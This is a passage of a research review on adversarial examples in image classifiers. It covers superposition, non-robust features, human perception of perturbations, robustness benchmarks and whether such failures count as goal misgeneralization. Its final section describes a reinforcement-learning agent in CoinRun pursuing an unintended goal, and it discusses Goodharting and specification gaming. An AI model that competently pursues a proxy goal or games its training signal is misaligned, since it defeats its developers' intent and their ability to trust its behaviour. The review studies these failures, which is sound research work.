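Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network receives 100 numbers, which serve as its features, compresses them into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct all 100. The researchers trained 30 such networks and varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, which in this model is exactly measurable as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. (The printed formula divides by the symbol for the number of features, which would keep the result at about 1 or below.) Small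 perturbations did more damage to networks with more superposition. When the researchers repeated the test with an attack designed by Elhage and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.99. The one exception was a drop in vulnerability when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis then reversed the experiment by training the toy networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. This reduced superposition no matter how rare the features were. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference was twice as high in the non-robust one. So in the toy model, superposition and robustness each affect the other. The evidence that superposition affects robustness is slightly less clean, because making features rarer also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and think it makes them underestimate the effect.

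Gorton and Lewis could test only the second half on real networks, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in them. They took ResNet-18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' internal values. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's output by combining a few directions from a large learned set. Using the same number of directions, the autoencoders approximated the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

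They write that they have no hypothesis for what else could have reduced the error, but the account of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, fewer features remain to be rebuilt. Superposition would also fall, but as a side effect of dropping the features that made the network vulnerable. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

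In the last stage of the ResNet-18, ordinary images activated about 126 of the autoencoder's directions on average. A one-step attack raised this only to 128, but PGD raised it to about 351. The increase under PGD is also ambiguous, because we would expect it both if attacks work through many interfering features and if they add many weak patterns that each predict the target class.

The toy model does show that superposition alone can make a network fragile, because its task has no classes and so no pattern in its inputs could predict one. How much of a real classifier's fragility comes from superposition is unknown, and Gorton and Lewis say they cannot quantify it. To explain the relabelling result, they suggest that perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". In doing so, they come close to conceding that real perturbations carry predictive patterns.

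### Small parts of visible things

A pattern may also be fragile because it is a small part of something larger. The texture of a dog's nose predicts "dog", and an attacker can alter it with a small change that leaves the shape of the whole dog intact. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* calls such patterns entangled with robust features and distinguishes them from accidental patterns in a dataset that are unrelated to the visible animal.

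A classifier trained on a dataset like D_det should depend on non-robust features. The researchers tested such a classifier on pictures rebuilt from a robust model, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier would do no better than chance on these pictures, and probably worse.

The classifier trained with fixed-rule labels scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, depending on how robust the source model was, which is barely above the 10% expected by chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, fairly clearly above chance at 11.1%. The paper treats both results as lower bounds because the misleading visible features reduce the score. Classifiers trained with random labels scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on ImageNet, but some of that accuracy may come from robust features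 that leaked into their training.

The same paper gives evidence that standard networks also learn features of their own. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of test pictures rebuilt from another standard ResNet-50, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust one. The paper attributes this gap to the fragile features of one standard network often being useless to another. The gap probably overstates that effect, because pictures rebuilt from a standard network also stay closer to the unrelated photos from which the process started, and those photos show the wrong class.

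### Sorting individual attacks

The theories so far try to explain adversarial examples in general. Crawford and colleagues instead sort them one by one, with their test based on four other copies of the network. The score of an attack that turns the photo $x_{src}$ into $x_{adv}$ is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho}$$

The function $\tilde f$ averages the copies' class probabilities, and *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average of this distance over pairs of ordinary photos from the original class and the target class. We divide by ρ because a more confident set of copies would produce larger distances for every pair.

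The table adds three cases to the standard CIFAR-10 network. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Network | L-infinity budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, SVHN | 3/255 | 47.7% | 34.7% |
| Standard, SVHN | 8/255 | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Standard, SVHN | 16/255 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
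| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained on robustified CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Trained on robustified CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

As with the standard CIFAR-10 network, quirks account for a smaller share of successful attacks as the budget grows. Crawford and colleagues suggest that exploiting a quirk usually takes a smaller change, but that PGD follows shared patterns when the budget is large enough, because those patterns shaped the loss throughout training.

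The exact shares depend on the cutoff. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks score below 0.1, but only 14.3% score below 0.01. An attack can also score above the cutoff without making the other networks classify the image as a cat, since a score of 0.2 is still much closer to "no change" than to "different animal".

The last two rows bear most directly on whether fragile features belong to the data or to the network. In the robustified pictures, only robust features were supposed to predict the label. If fragile features came with the data, a network trained on these pictures should have none to exploit, and an attacker would have to rely on quirks. But at 8/255, where the network had lost nearly all its accuracy, only 9.6% of the successful attacks relied on quirks. The network and its copies had learned shared fragile features from the robustified pictures.

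Crawford and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the dataset again, this time from the network they had trained on the robustified pictures. The new pictures looked much like those rebuilt from a standard model, with little visible trace of their intended class. Their explanation is that a dataset does not uniquely determine which features a network learns. A robust feature, such as the shape of a dog, can consist of many fine patterns that each predict the label. Standard training on pictures of that shape may pick up the fine patterns and not the shape.

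A result from Li and colleagues fits this. They trained a network on a robustified dataset with the usual data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as crops) and tested it with AutoAttack. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it classified 18.9% of photos correctly, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues' much lower figures came from networks trained without augmentation. The original experiment therefore looks somewhat better than it did from those figures, at least for L2 attacks. Networks trained on much the same kind of pictures can also differ considerably in robustness depending on how they are trained.

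### Help and harm on ordinary pictures

If non-robust features are in the data, they should affect accuracy when nobody is attacking. Mouton and colleagues measured this on five collections of small medical images, including tissue samples, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They gave random new labels to adversarial examples made with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, then trained fresh networks on them. On ordinary tissue images, these networks reached 59.2% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class), against 11% for guessing. On X-rays for pneumonia, they reached 81.6%, against 50% for guessing.

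Because the new labels were random, robust features may have contributed to these scores, as Goh found for D_rand. The comparison with adversarial training avoids that problem. Standard networks scored 88.6% on the tissue images and robust ones 76.1%. On the retinal scans they scored 82.9% and 72.6%. Across the five collections, adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. This drop is an imperfect measure of what non-robust features contribute, since adversarial training is also a harder task and may make networks learn the robust features less well.

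The order reversed when Mouton and colleagues tested the same networks on images degraded by noise, blur, altered contrast, compression and similar defects. Accuracy on tissue images fell to 24.9% for the standard network and 45.8% for the robust one. On retinal scans, it was 27.7% and 60.9%. The exception was pneumonia, where the robust network did not do best. In most of these collections, then, the fragile patterns predict the label only when the images come from the same kind of equipment and processing. Training on degraded images might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not try it.

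Non-robust features can also mislead a classifier on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and a slightly robust ResNet-50 on the 50,000 photos of the ImageNet validation set.

| Which network was right | Photos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the standard one | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the robust one | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

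The standard network's 5.7-point advantage is thus a gain on 10% of the photos minus a loss on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 photos "jammed" and argue that non-robust features push the standard network toward wrong labels on them. The share of jammed photos ranged from 3.1% to 5.3% with other architectures and other robust models.

When they removed the finest detail from the jammed photos, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. The test included only photos it had previously got wrong, so any change could only improve its score. But random guesses among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the correct class must often have scored close to the wrong one. Next they transplanted the fine detail of jammed photos onto other photos that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the jammed photo's wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases.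 The misleading cue therefore does not work independently of the photo it came from. It seems to depend on how the detail lines up with the rest of the photo, as one would expect of features entangled with visible shapes.

The set of jammed photos is quite unstable. Cropping 2% from the edges freed 738 of the 2,140 photos, but 873 others became jammed. Zhang and colleagues compared sets of jammed photos found with different architectures, and two sets typically shared less than 15% of their combined photos. Whether a photo is jammed depends mostly on the pair of networks and only slightly on the photo.

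This instability also raises doubt about the cause. Two standard networks trained from different starting points would classify some photos differently even if they were equally robust. Zhang and colleagues define their sets only by comparing a standard network with a robust one, so we can't tell how much of the 4.3% comes from this ordinary variation. The experiment with fine detail suggests that non-robust features contribute to some of the differences, but 4.3% should be treated as an upper estimate of how often they are the cause.

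### Where the findings conflict

Several of these results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different examples. Nakkiran's perturbations and the low-scoring attacks in Crawford and colleagues' tests exploit one network, while D_det shows that other perturbations carry patterns that many networks can use. The results for the medical images and the jammed photos are also compatible, because a feature can raise accuracy on average and still point to the wrong class in a few photos out of a hundred.

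Li and colleagues disagree with Ilyas and colleagues largely over the meaning of "useful", and their measurements do not contradict each other. The features correlate with the label, but they do little to help a network that learns without labels.

Li and colleagues take the weak robustness of networks trained on the robustified pictures as evidence of another vulnerability besides fragile features, but Crawford and colleagues argue that the fragile features come back. The measurements by Crawford and colleagues favour their own explanation for attacks of size 8/255. At 3/255, however, about 40% of the successful attacks were quirks, so both causes contribute to small attacks.

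The dimpled manifold model and the claim that superposition is the main cause also conflict with the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues. Under either one, a network could be fragile even if the perturbation contained no pattern predictive of the target class. D_det is evidence against either as a complete explanation. Superposition might still determine how small a perturbation an attacker needs to activate a predictive pattern. To test this, someone would have to change the amount of superposition in a real classifier while keeping its training data and other features the same.

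The best-supported answer is that the patterns D_det transmits belong partly to the data and partly to the network. The photos contain the correlation between these patterns and the label, and training with labels rewards a network for using it. But which of many equally predictive patterns the network uses, and how small a change will reverse them, depend on the network and its training, as shown by the return of fragile features in networks trained on the robustified pictures.

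## How far do these features differ from what people see?

People learned to see in quite different circumstances from image classifiers, so they may rely on different patterns in a photo. If non-robust features were strictly "incomprehensible to humans", as Ilyas and colleagues put it, a perturbation made for a network would affect people no more than similar noise of the same size.

### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

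Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, since a pattern that fools many networks seemed more likely to fool people too. Before each picture reached the networks, they passed it through a filter that blurs the outer parts, as the eye does, so that the attack could not use detail that people cannot see.

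In one experiment, 38 people saw altered pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The L-infinity limit on the changes was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so they were visible on the screen.

A perturbation this large might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers added the same perturbations upside down. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures, while the unflipped ones succeeded on 57% to 89%. People also made more mistakes with the unflipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with unflipped perturbations than with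 flipped ones in an experiment with the same design and number of participants.

In another condition, neither of the two labels was correct. For example, participants saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. Degrading a picture of an aeroplane would not by itself make it look more like a dog than a cat, so the perturbations must have contained something that people associate with the target class.

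Elsayed and colleagues judged that the same perturbations generally don't fool people who can look for as long as they like. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small effect without a time limit: people's error rate on cats and dogs was 13.5% with unflipped perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They acknowledge that the large perturbations may have hidden important parts of the animals.

### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

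To avoid this problem, Veerabadran and colleagues ran further experiments with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and no time limit. In the most informative one, participants saw two copies of the same photo, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds they had to say which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who just preferred the cleaner copy would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall.

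The 389 participants agreed with the networks at rates 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. Even with perturbations of size 2/255, they agreed on 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable effect. A network not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. When participants had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors even with perturbations of size 16/255.

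These results are evidence against calling the patterns "incomprehensible", at least when they fool several networks at once. But they also show that people give the same patterns far less weight than networks do. At the smallest budget, a perturbation that changes a network's answer outright shifts about two in every hundred choices people make.

A forced choice can also exaggerate how much people understand. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate which label a machine will choose for more conspicuous images, including some that look like television static. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reports that the agreement is weak, varies a lot between participants and images, and partly reflects educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell nearly to chance when the researchers controlled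 for the choice of images and the available answers. The participants in the omelette experiment may likewise have picked up a faint cue without seeing anything like a cat.

### Averaging 2,700 perturbations

A single perturbation looks like noise to people, but it may contain fragments of something recognisable. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* looks for these fragments by averaging perturbations of the same photo across many networks:

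$$V(x)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}V_i\left(x+N_{ij}\right)$$

Here $V_i$ is the perturbation that network *i* yields, and $N_{ij}$ is a little random noise added to the photo *x* beforehand. Each of the 270 networks receives ten noisy copies of the photo and yields a slightly different perturbation for each, so the average covers 2,700 perturbations. Averaging mostly cancels patterns peculiar to one network and keeps those that many networks share.

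The researchers did this for 200 ImageNet photos from 20 classes and showed people only the averaged perturbations, with the contrast increased. For one common attack, people named the original photo's class 80.7% of the time, against 5% by guessing. The averaged perturbation for a shark photo, for instance, showed the outline of a shark. A network classified the averaged perturbations correctly 56.0% of the time but did no better than chance on perturbations from a single network.

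These shapes also contribute to the attack. When the researchers kept only the part of the perturbation that covered the labelled object, the average accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. The part covering the background reduced it only to between 61% and 69%, although the background was slightly larger.

However, these attacks had no target class and only had to make the networks wrong. The recognisable shape was mostly a faint negative of the object already in the photo, which reduced the object's contrast. The relabelling experiments depended on features of the target class. The paper also finds such features, but they are subtler, and its examples are of closely related classes. A hen perturbed towards "cock" gets a larger, redder comb, and a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" gets orange fur and stronger stripes. For very different classes, such as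 a car and a snake, the networks add different features from one another, and these tend to cancel in the average.

Averaging also removes much of what people would probably find least familiar. The result therefore shows that perturbations contain some recognisable features, but not that a network trained on perturbations from a single ResNet-50 learned mainly from those features.

### Changes found with robust models

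The perturbations described so far mostly came from standard networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared them with perturbations from robust networks. They used a standard ResNet-50 and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They perturbed photos from Restricted ImageNet with each network, and online participants saw each perturbed photo for 200 milliseconds before choosing one of nine animal categories.

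The largest limit on image changes in the main comparison was an L2 distance of 30. This is ten times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used for their relabelled Restricted ImageNet photos, but less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photos, which is 130. A change of this size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each colour value by about 8% of its range. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people still recognise objects reliably after random changes this large.

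Perturbations from the standard network barely affected people's answers. With perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photo of the target category, within the same budget, had practically no effect. The perturbations disrupted people's answers about as much at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the disruption doesn't depend on extremely short exposures.

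Veerabadran and colleagues found that standard networks' perturbations do influence people, but their method differed from that of Gaziv and colleagues. They attacked several networks together rather than one, and they asked people to compare two pictures, which can reveal a slight preference, rather than to name what they saw.

The experiment is good evidence that adversarial training moves a network's categories towards human ones. To measure how far, Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different starting point. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted that network. People hardly responded to perturbations made with standard networks, so there was little to compare. Training with a larger perturbation budget did not always bring the categories closer, since perturbations made with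 the network trained at a budget of 10 changed people's answers less efficiently than those made with the network trained at 3.

If most viewers see a cat in the altered picture, "cat" may be the right answer, so it would be misleading to say that these perturbations fool people the way ordinary adversarial examples fool networks. A random change of size 30 spreads over the whole picture, but a planned change of the same size can be used to draw something. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photo with a pineapple at an L2 distance of only 19.

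### When a network should change its answer

A search guided by a network finds only changes that affect the network's output, so it cannot find changes that matter to people but leave the output the same. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such changes in MNIST digits, where networks can withstand quite large perturbations.

Their program alters a digit by first finding the most similar training picture of a different digit, after trying small shifts and rotations. It then divides the difference between the two pictures into clusters of pixels and adds only some of those clusters to the original. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but networks that are too robust still classify the result as a 3. The program uses a different method for L-infinity budgets, but it also moves the picture towards a digit of another class.

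Forty people labelled the altered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The table shows how often alterations succeeded, and how often two networks agreed with people on digits whose human label had changed. The robust network was trained adversarially with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of change | People agreed on a new digit | Standard network agreed with people | Robust network agreed with people |
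|---|---|---|---|
| A limited number of pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The percentages for the networks come from at most a few dozen digits per row, but the robust network did worse each time. Adversarial training rewards a network for labeling every picture within the perturbation budget around a 3 as "3". If some of those pictures look like a 5 to people, the network is trained to label them "3" anyway.

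Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label on 87% of the test digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand within this limit, the network disagreed with the human labels 88% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but the original labels it preserved often no longer matched what people saw.

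This excessive robustness doesn't lower ordinary test scores because MNIST contains clean, centred digits and few borderline cases. In such a dataset, some features predict the label and resist large perturbations, although people would not use them to define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. Like non-robust features, they predict the dataset's labels without matching human judgement.

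A smaller budget does not fully solve the problem. For a single photo, the same budget may be large enough to replace a small object but too small to allow harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task itself.

The same problem affects the standard benchmark for colour photos. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked photos that the network got wrong. They were right on about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points less than on the unattacked versions. The team used these labels and GPT-4's to class 727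 of the photos as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted the visible image. On 39% of the invalid photos, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network.

More than a quarter of the network's errors were therefore on pictures that people also found misleading or unclear. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team. But the result agrees with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks often change what people see.

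### What networks accept as a cat

One can also start with random noise and ask how much it has to change before a network is confident that it shows a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, did this for 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. They adjusted each noise picture until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%, and then measured how varied the finished pictures were:

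$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The λs are the variances of the pictures along uncorrelated directions. If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, *d* is 10.

Real CIFAR-10 photos of one class have a *d* of about 10, while the pictures that a standard network accepted had a *d* of about 3,060, close to the maximum of 3,072. For the most robust networks, *d* was about 250. Most of the accepted pictures looked like noise, even for a network with 43% accuracy under attack. For a network with 71% accuracy under attack, some were recognisable as a dog, a deer or a horse.

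Salvatore and colleagues propose that the enormous variety of pictures a network accepts causes adversarial examples. The measurement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the search stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after very small changes to the starting noise, so the finished pictures vary in nearly every direction, as the noise did. A high *d* may therefore be partly a result of the fragility it is supposed to explain. But the remaining difference between 250 and 10 suggests that even the best robust networks accept many pictures that no person would.

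Larger and more varied training data did not remove the problem. Salvatore and colleagues ran the same test on CLIP, a model trained on a massive collection of images with text to match pictures to descriptions. At full resolution, the pictures it accepted for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a *d* above 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photos. Using a string of random letters as the description gave much the same result. However, the researchers required a matching score of 0.6, while real photos typically score only about 0.3 for a simple description, so the test may exaggerate how badly CLIP matches human categories in normal use.

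Another suggested difference is that networks rely on texture and people on shape. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbouring patches, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. Both learned from the same data and were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. On pictures with altered textures, the self-attention network had a shape bias of 46.9% and the convolutional network 41.7%. Participants then compared one perturbation from each network, both aimed at the same class, and more often chose the self-attention network's as looking more like that class. Its perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely.

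The training data were the same, so this difference comes from the design of the networks. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite earlier research in which larger networks and training sets narrowed the gap with people for ordinary image corruption. The networks did better than people on some kinds of noise, but they still made systematically different mistakes. GPT-4, a much larger and more general model, correctly classified 44% of Bartoldson and colleagues' 2,629 attacked photos, 20 percentage points less than the human raters, even though the attack targeted a different network. Greater scale therefore seems to help more with ordinary corruption than with adversarial perturbations.

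### How much of the gap training closes

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the dataset and the budget. The table gives Bunzel's 2026 figures for the most robust model in each category, all measured with AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Robust model, ordinary photos | Robust model, attacked photos | Best standard model, ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
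| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The newest models in this comparison date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71%, but the difference is under two percentage points.

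Robust models are less accurate than the best standard models on ordinary photos, partly because the best standard models have different designs and sometimes more training data. The 30 robust ImageNet models are on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best standard model, but only 8.5 points less accurate than standard models of the same design.

Only CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a human score for comparison, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at 90.46%. They assume that people would correctly label every attacked photo that their network got right, so the estimate is probably somewhat too high. The attacks also targeted the network, and nobody can compute the worst perturbation for a person in the same way. Standard networks score practically zero under these attacks. Adversarial training has closed about five-sixths of the gap between that and the human score, but it lowers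 accuracy on ordinary photos by about six percentage points.

The fraction applies only to small changes of the kind used in training. Adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog, for example, and on MNIST it made networks miss changes that people noticed. Even on CIFAR-10, the rest of the gap will be hard to close by scaling up current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from trends across hundreds of training runs that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching the human score would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

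## Does reliance on them show a wrong goal?

On the wrong-goal reading, a network trained on labelled photos of dogs and cats learned to detect something that accompanies the label in ordinary photos, such as fine patterns common in pictures of cats. When an attacker adds those patterns to a photo of a dog, the network detects them, as it did in training, and labels the photo "cat".

A system can rely on an unintended cue without having an unintended goal, and the definitions of goal misgeneralization set conditions for telling the two apart. Some of the evidence fits the idea of a wrong goal well. Classifiers trained on D_det followed the added patterns more often than the visible animal, and people hardly respond to perturbations that completely change a network's answer.

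### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents, which are programs that choose actions, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. A computer generates many different levels, so the agent has to learn to deal with enemies and obstacles in general rather than memorise one route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the dangers and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

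Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it probably collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

This behaviour fits the target "run to the wall" as well as "run to the right", because in training the coin had always stood next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, which rules out "run to the wall" as a description of its behaviour. Yet the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. Two parts of one trained system had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

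To define goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a record of behaviour τ:

$$P(\tau\mid\text{agent})=\sum_R P(R)\,P(\tau\mid R), \qquad P(\tau\mid\text{device})=\sum_d P(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

The formula on the left gives the probability of the behaviour if the system is pursuing some goal, expressed as a reward function *R*. The one on the right gives its probability if the system is a "device" that follows some fixed rule *d*. *P(R)* and *P(d)* are the prior probabilities of each goal and rule, assigned before anyone sees the behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little of the intended reward in a new environment and its behaviour is on average more probable under the goal explanation.

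The researchers calculated both quantities for movements on a small grid. One simulated agent kept going to where its goal had been in training, and the method gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. Another agent had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else, and the method gave a probability of about 7% that it was pursuing a goal.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization also covers systems that do not use reinforcement learning, and it adds the condition that the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires in the new setting. A model misgeneralizes its goal if it has these capabilities but its untuned behaviour fits some other goal. If it lacks them, Shah and colleagues count the error as a capability failure. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to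 do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch.

Image classifiers can meet these conditions. Shah and colleagues list several that relied on a misleading cue. One was trained to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and it then labeled any picture with snow as a wolf. They interpret its goal as detecting snow.

### The conditions applied to the dog photo

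Langosco and colleagues call separating the two kinds of failure "difficult in supervised learning" (learning from labelled examples). It is easier in a game, where an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to the outcomes it steers towards. The CoinRun agent shows its competence by dodging enemies, whichever way it is heading. A classifier's only action is to give a label, so a wrong label has to serve as evidence about both its competence and its goal.

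When the perturbation in an altered photo contains patterns that predict "cat" in ordinary photos, one can reasonably describe the network's answer as competent detection of those patterns. That description fails for Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations and for the quirks that Crawford and colleagues found behind most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation budgets. Those perturbations contain little that would predict "cat" anywhere else, so the network is malfunctioning. The two kinds of altered photo can look identical to a person.

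A single coherent alternative target is harder to identify for the classifier. "Run to the right" is a short description that predicts what the agent will do in new levels, but nobody has given a comparable description of what the network detects when it answers "cat". In the CIFAR-10 photos, Goh found no single linear pattern that was both useful and non-robust, only a sum of many weak ones. Different networks also share only some of their non-robust features, so the supposed target would change from one training run to the next.

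A wrong goal has to be simpler to describe than the network itself, or calling it a goal explains nothing. If the target were defined as "whatever this network labels as a cat", every classifier would pursue its target perfectly, including one with random parameters. The definitions rule this out. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task on which the model does almost as well as possible, and Langosco and colleagues use priors that can make an absurdly complicated goal very improbable.

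The test cases also differ in how they arise. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin at random, without searching for positions that would make the agent fail. The altered dog photo came from a search for an error, and random noise of the same size rarely changes the network's answer. Such a search could also find failures in a system with exactly the intended goal and a few small weaknesses, so the failure in CoinRun is much stronger evidence of a wrong goal than an adversarial example is.

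### An argument about a panda

AI alignment researchers have disagreed about how to classify adversarial examples. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness along two axes, capabilities and alignment, because a system can fail in a new situation either by breaking down or by competently achieving the wrong objective. Mikulik considered the second kind of failure generally more dangerous. It might even be better if some systems became confused in new situations.

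In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. Another offered an adversarial picture of a panda, arguing that the system is only a classifier and contains no mesa-optimiser (a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective).

The lack of a mesa-optimiser doesn't establish that the panda error is a capability failure, though it may still be one. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both hold that goal misgeneralization can occur without internal search, and the snow detector is also only a classifier.

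The next commenter asked why misclassifying the panda is not a failure of the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. This is a fair challenge to the argument from mesa-optimisers, but it doesn't show that the network has the wrong goal. A network that misclassifies a badly blurred panda also fails to classify pandas accurately. For the error to count as goal misgeneralization, the network would also have to be doing some other task well.

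A third comment suggested that, insofar as the panda is not a capability problem, it is a case of Goodharting. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. Here the measure is the training loss, which rewards the use of non-robust features and does not reward resistance to perturbations. The comment added that fragile features which hardly help performance could also survive training, since nothing in the loss removes them.

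The Goodharting account describes the cause well, but it does not exclude goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the feedback itself is wrong. In ordinary training, the feedback on each dog photo is correct. But the training set contains no altered dogs, so the feedback fits several rules that would label them differently, and the system can learn an unintended goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also treats Goodharting and misgeneralization together. It argues that training on a finite sample changes the objective, and that the learned function will generally misgeneralize when features that used to occur together no longer do. Even an unlimited supply of ordinary photos, though, would still favor the non-robust features discussed here, because they also predict labels on test photos.

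The same commenter gave a clearer example of a capability failure, a robot that plans its movements by searching for those with the highest reward. In unfamiliar surroundings, the search often finds poor movements. The robot's reward function is written down, so anyone can check that these movements earn less reward than others would. One could still infer a different reward function under which the poor movements are optimal, but the commenter thought this was "probably going too far". A trained classifier has no separately stored goal to check, so it is harder to tell whether the panda case shows a capability failure or a wrong goal.

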